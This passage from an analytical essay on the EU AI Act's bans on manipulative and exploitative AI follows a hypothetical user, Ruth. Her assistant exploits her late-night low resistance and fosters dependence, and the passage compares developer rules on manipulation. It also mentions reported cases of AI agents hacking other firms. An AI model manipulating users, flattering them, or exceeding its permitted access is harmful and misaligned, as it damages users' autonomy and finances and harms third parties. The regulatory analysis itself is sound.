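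The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks. According to the European Commission, making an informed decision requires understanding the options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Ruth may have read about the exit fee, but she did not know why the offer came at eleven. The Commission requires more understanding than DeGrazia and Millum do.

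The developer can't rely much on the fact that everything the assistant said was true, because the Commission adopts the consumer law principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. An authority normally assesses how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but it can consider one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised.

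A complaint is most likely to fail on the requirement that the harm be significant. Early drafts of the ban covered only physical and psychological harm, but the final Act also covers financial harm. Losing €9,000 would probably count as significant for Ruth, though that depends partly on how vulnerable she is and whether she can recover the money. If the assistant had instead sold a million people a useless €5 subscription, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because the Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant. Repeated small losses to the same person could still count, because *Recital 29*, an explanatory note in the Act, covers harms that build up over time.

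### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people are already less able to make such decisions and to protect themselves. If Ruth were 85 with a failing memory, and the assistant had singled her out for that reason, this would be the easier ban to apply.

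Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely. Lonely users would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), under which exploiting other weaknesses can still be a manipulative technique, as would users who are merely gullible or too dependent on a chatbot. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft would have protected people with known or predicted personality traits, but the final text dropped this protection.

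### What a user's agreement changes

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote another part of the June 2023 draft, which exempted subliminal techniques used for approved therapeutic purposes with the person's specific informed consent. The final Act dropped this exemption from Article 5. Recital 29 instead says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, and gives explicit consent as an example of what those standards require. Recitals are not binding, but courts can use them to interpret the law.

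Consent is therefore only part of the medical exception. A psychologist may be able to use AI-driven subliminal techniques on a patient who has explicitly agreed, but an app does not become medical treatment just because it is labelled a therapist and has a consent box to tick. Franklin and colleagues worried about the exemption even in its stricter form, because the EU's medicines agency did not regulate digital therapies.

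Consent can also matter outside medicine. The European Commission says that a system using subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language is not manipulative if it is transparent and users can freely choose whether to use it. In this example, the user knows about the influence and has chosen it, so her agreement helps to show that the technique falls outside the ban, rather than excusing a banned technique.

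This reasoning has limits, because Recital 29 also covers techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to press her about saving money whenever her resistance is low. If her savings grow, the assistant has done no significant harm and the ban does not apply. If she loses her savings, the developer could cite her request as evidence that she made an informed decision. But an authority might find that by eleven at night she could no longer resist, and Article 5(1)(a) does not list earlier agreement as a defence. The guidelines do not discuss such a case. The most plausible reading is that agreement can help show that a system does not meet the conditions of the ban, but cannot make its conduct lawful if it meets them all.

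Consent seems to play no part in another of the Commission's examples. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, which causes them some stress and discomfort. The Commission considers this lawful because the long-term health benefits outweigh the discomfort, and it does not consider whether people agreed to subliminal influence. A consent constraint would forbid using these techniques without their agreement. Data protection or consumer law might still require permission.

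The EU has written consent directly into one of its AI bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, alongside the existing bans on manipulation, aimed at sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". This is much closer to a consent constraint than the bans on manipulation are. Consent also suits this harm better than it suits manipulation, because the person in the picture is usually not the one talking to the AI, so the system has less opportunity to influence whether they consent.

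### Behaviour and preferences

Franklin and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. An AI system might alter someone's preferences long before she acts on them, and until she does, a regulator has no distorted behaviour to point to. They proposed an explicit ban on purposefully and materially distorting people's preferences.

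The final text did not adopt this proposal. The guidelines go part of the way, because they count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a way of impairing their decisions. Their account of subliminal techniques also covers influence on a person's values that she is unaware of. This closely follows a definition proposed by Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*

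But the ban still applies only if the person behaves differently and someone suffers, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Bob, whose system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, would probably fall outside it if he only watched videos at home and enjoyed them. Ruth's case is harder. After a year of letting the assistant answer her messages, she has lost interest in her friends. Her isolation might count as psychological harm, but she says she is delighted. A regulator could find that the assistant had harmed her only by judging her life by preferences she no longer has.

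The law's caution can be defended. Schools and newspapers also change what people want, and Franklin and colleagues' proposal would forbid only "distorting" preferences, which assumes that someone can say what those preferences would otherwise have been. Designers of preference models face the same difficulty when they choose a baseline. The harm requirement at least gives regulators something they can investigate, but it doesn't protect people from a system that changes them and makes them happy about the change.

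### Are the terms too vague?

Bermúdez and colleagues were more concerned about the word "subliminal", and the draft they examined covered no other kind of technique. Psychologists usually reserve the word for stimuli that people don't notice, such as an image flashed too quickly to see, and these have weak, very short-lived effects. People can see many of the more worrying techniques. For example, to discourage drivers from ending their shifts, Uber told them how close they were to an arbitrary target, such as $6 away from earning $40.

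The final Act addresses this criticism fairly well by extending the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques and to influence that people notice but cannot resist. The guidelines' definition of an informed decision also resembles one Franklin and colleagues proposed, which required people to understand how the AI was influencing them.

Other terms remain difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of posts about the bans, describes the threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective. It singles out the test of whether a technique affects how people form values and opinions, which may be hard to apply. The guidelines sometimes add to the difficulty. They treat a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent as potentially harmful, but allow one that uses human-like features to be more engaging without causing unhealthy attachment.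 The two apps might look identical until users of one became dependent. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so large, which suggests that doubtful cases will often go in the company's favour.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. Anyone can complain to them, including people the system has not affected, which is useful because a manipulated person may not realize it. But early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

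In October 2026, Euronews reported an inquiry by the EU's AI Office (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). Euronews called the inquiry the first test of the rules, and it is about hacking, so it seems that no regulator had yet publicly tested the ban on manipulation.

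Ruth might also struggle to find the right authority. An Irish bill published in February 2026 would divide enforcement among several bodies, including the central bank for financial services, the media regulator for some practices on online platforms, and the data protection authority for others. A complaint about her savings would probably go to the central bank, but one about the messages to her friends might go elsewhere, even though the same assistant used the same records of when she says yes in both cases.

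### Rules written by the developers

Developers have their own rules on manipulation. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and ranks its rules by who can override them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists dangerous capabilities and requires the company to respond when a model gets close to having one. The company added harmful manipulation to the list in September 2025. The table compares the three documents, using the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

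| | Forbidden whatever the user agrees to | What the user can permit | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Influencing her by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing her reasoning | Role-play in which Claude claims to be human; one-sided arguments she asks for | Audits before release, partly run by other AI models |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering her towards the model's own agenda, including by psychological manipulation | Lies she explicitly asks for, such as in a game; one-sided arguments | Tests before release, including for sycophancy and emotional reliance |
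| Google DeepMind's framework | No specific conduct; the company must assess and reduce the risk when a model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe, large-scale harm | Not covered | Experiments on people, among other tests |

Anthropic's rule is stricter than the EU's because it applies even when no one is harmed. If Claude told Ruth that a good savings account was about to close to new customers when it wasn't, Claude would break the constitution even if she made money. A business that builds a product on Claude cannot authorise this. Anthropic treats not manipulating people as part of honesty, which it says should be close to an absolute rule, although manipulation is not on the constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions.

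The constitution gives Claude a simple check: if it is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles Blumenthal-Barby's question of what the person would think if she knew about the influence. But it relies on the model to judge its own conduct, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did this badly. The constitution also allows Claude to let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. That is sensible for someone who wants working code and does not want to learn programming. For Ruth, it has the same weakness as later approval, because the reliance may have changed what she would endorse.

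OpenAI's rule about lying is the closest of these to a consent rule. By default the model must not mislead the user, and only the user can lift this protection, not a business that builds an app with the model. This is how a waiver should work, since the protection belongs to the person who could be misled. The rule against steering has a possible gap, because it concerns the model's own agenda, and an assistant that pushes savings accounts is serving the company that deployed it. OpenAI partly closes this gap by separately prohibiting the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

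Google DeepMind's framework would not help Ruth, since one person's savings are far below its threshold. It is more useful as a guide to testing. In the company's 2026 experiments, which compared conversations to static cards, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed people's minds. An audit that only looks for such tactics in transcripts could therefore miss a model that influences people effectively without them. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its framework for dangerous capabilities and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

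A written rule also does not ensure that training follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o, and the preference model that Anthropic's researchers examined did not select against disempowering replies. Regulators can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but developers' own rules are mostly enforced by the developers themselves.

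Even a model that followed all its developer's rules might not protect Ruth from the eleven o'clock offer. The company that sells her the assistant could use separate software to decide when to start the conversation, and the model would receive only a request to describe a savings account. It could describe the account honestly and answer all her questions. The AI Act is better suited to this case because it applies to the whole system and to the company that deploys it. The records of when Ruth says yes would be evidence.
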